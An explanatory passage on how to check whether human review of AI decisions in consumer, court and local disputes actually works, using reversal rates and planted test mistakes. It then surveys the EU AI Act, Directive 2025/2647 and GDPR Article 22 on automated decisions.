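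So human review can work, at least when reviewers have enough time and the AI's reasons are easy to check. The court's own staff have more experience than the students but less than half as much time. Questions such as whether a debt is too old also have correct answers, so the AI's mistakes are easier to recognise than in a dispute about offensive speech.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 paper, reports that most work on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, which may help explain why better evidence is hard to find. Organisations that use AI could help by publishing how often their reviewers reverse its decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI's outputs, why, and how long they spend. It adds that a high correction rate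 is not necessarily good, so someone should also read a selection of the cases.

The law students' results support this warning. When students decided that a case failed the requirement about the date of the last payment, they were right only 41 per cent of the time without the AI and 57 per cent of the time with it. A court that rewarded reviewers for rejecting more cases would have got many more wrong rejections.

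The rate at which human reviewers reverse an AI's decisions is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. If they reverse 2 per cent of its decisions, they may be catching every mistake of an AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, or missing most of the mistakes of one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overruling it doesn't harm their careers. An organisation could also mix such cases into reviewers' daily work. A low reversal rate probably means that the AI is good if reviewers catch 90 out of 100 planted mistakes, but that they aren't paying attention if they catch only 15.

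Planted mistakes are less useful in disputes about values, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In these disputes, two reviewers could judge the same cases without seeing the AI's decisions. The panel should investigate if the reviewers usually agree with each other but not with the AI, or if the AI hides the neighbours' posts much more often than the reviewers would.

Publishing these figures might make a system less popular at first. People in the British experiment on AI in government lost trust when they read about risks such as decisions that nobody could fully challenge. A platform that reports that its reviewers miss a third of planted mistakes could look worse than one that only advertises "human oversight", even if the second platform's reviewers miss more, so regulators may have to require every platform to publish the figures.

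### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help courts or out-of-court dispute bodies with legal reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) lists requirements that such a system may have to meet before it reaches the market, including risk management, testing, technical documentation, human oversight and an assessment of whether it complies with the law.

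The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) usually classify AI used in arbitration as high-risk because awards are binding, while AI used in mediation usually isn't because the parties can refuse to agree. AI used in a consumer dispute scheme is included even if the scheme's decisions bind only the trader. A system can be high-risk without recommending a decision, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, human involvement doesn't change its classification. A court therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having a judge sign what the AI writes.

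An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

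The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) comes closer to allowing appeals against automated decisions in consumer disputes. Under the directive, dispute bodies should tell the parties in advance if they use automation to help reach an outcome, and either party should be able to ask a person at that body to review the result. The reviewer must be competent, independent and impartial. These safeguards also cover software too simple to count as AI.

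Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

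In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a human follow the computer's decision. The GDPR may soon change, however. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their position on amendments on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come.

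Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR deals well with political disputes. The AI Act's rules on dispute resolution probably wouldn't apply to an AI that a council uses to choose a site for a shelter, because the council is not a court or a dispute resolution body. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from automated decisions about them as individuals, and the choice of a building is not usually one. National planning law would still apply, but these EU rules would restrict an AI that arbitrates a builder's €5,000 claim more closely than one that decides where a town puts its shelter.
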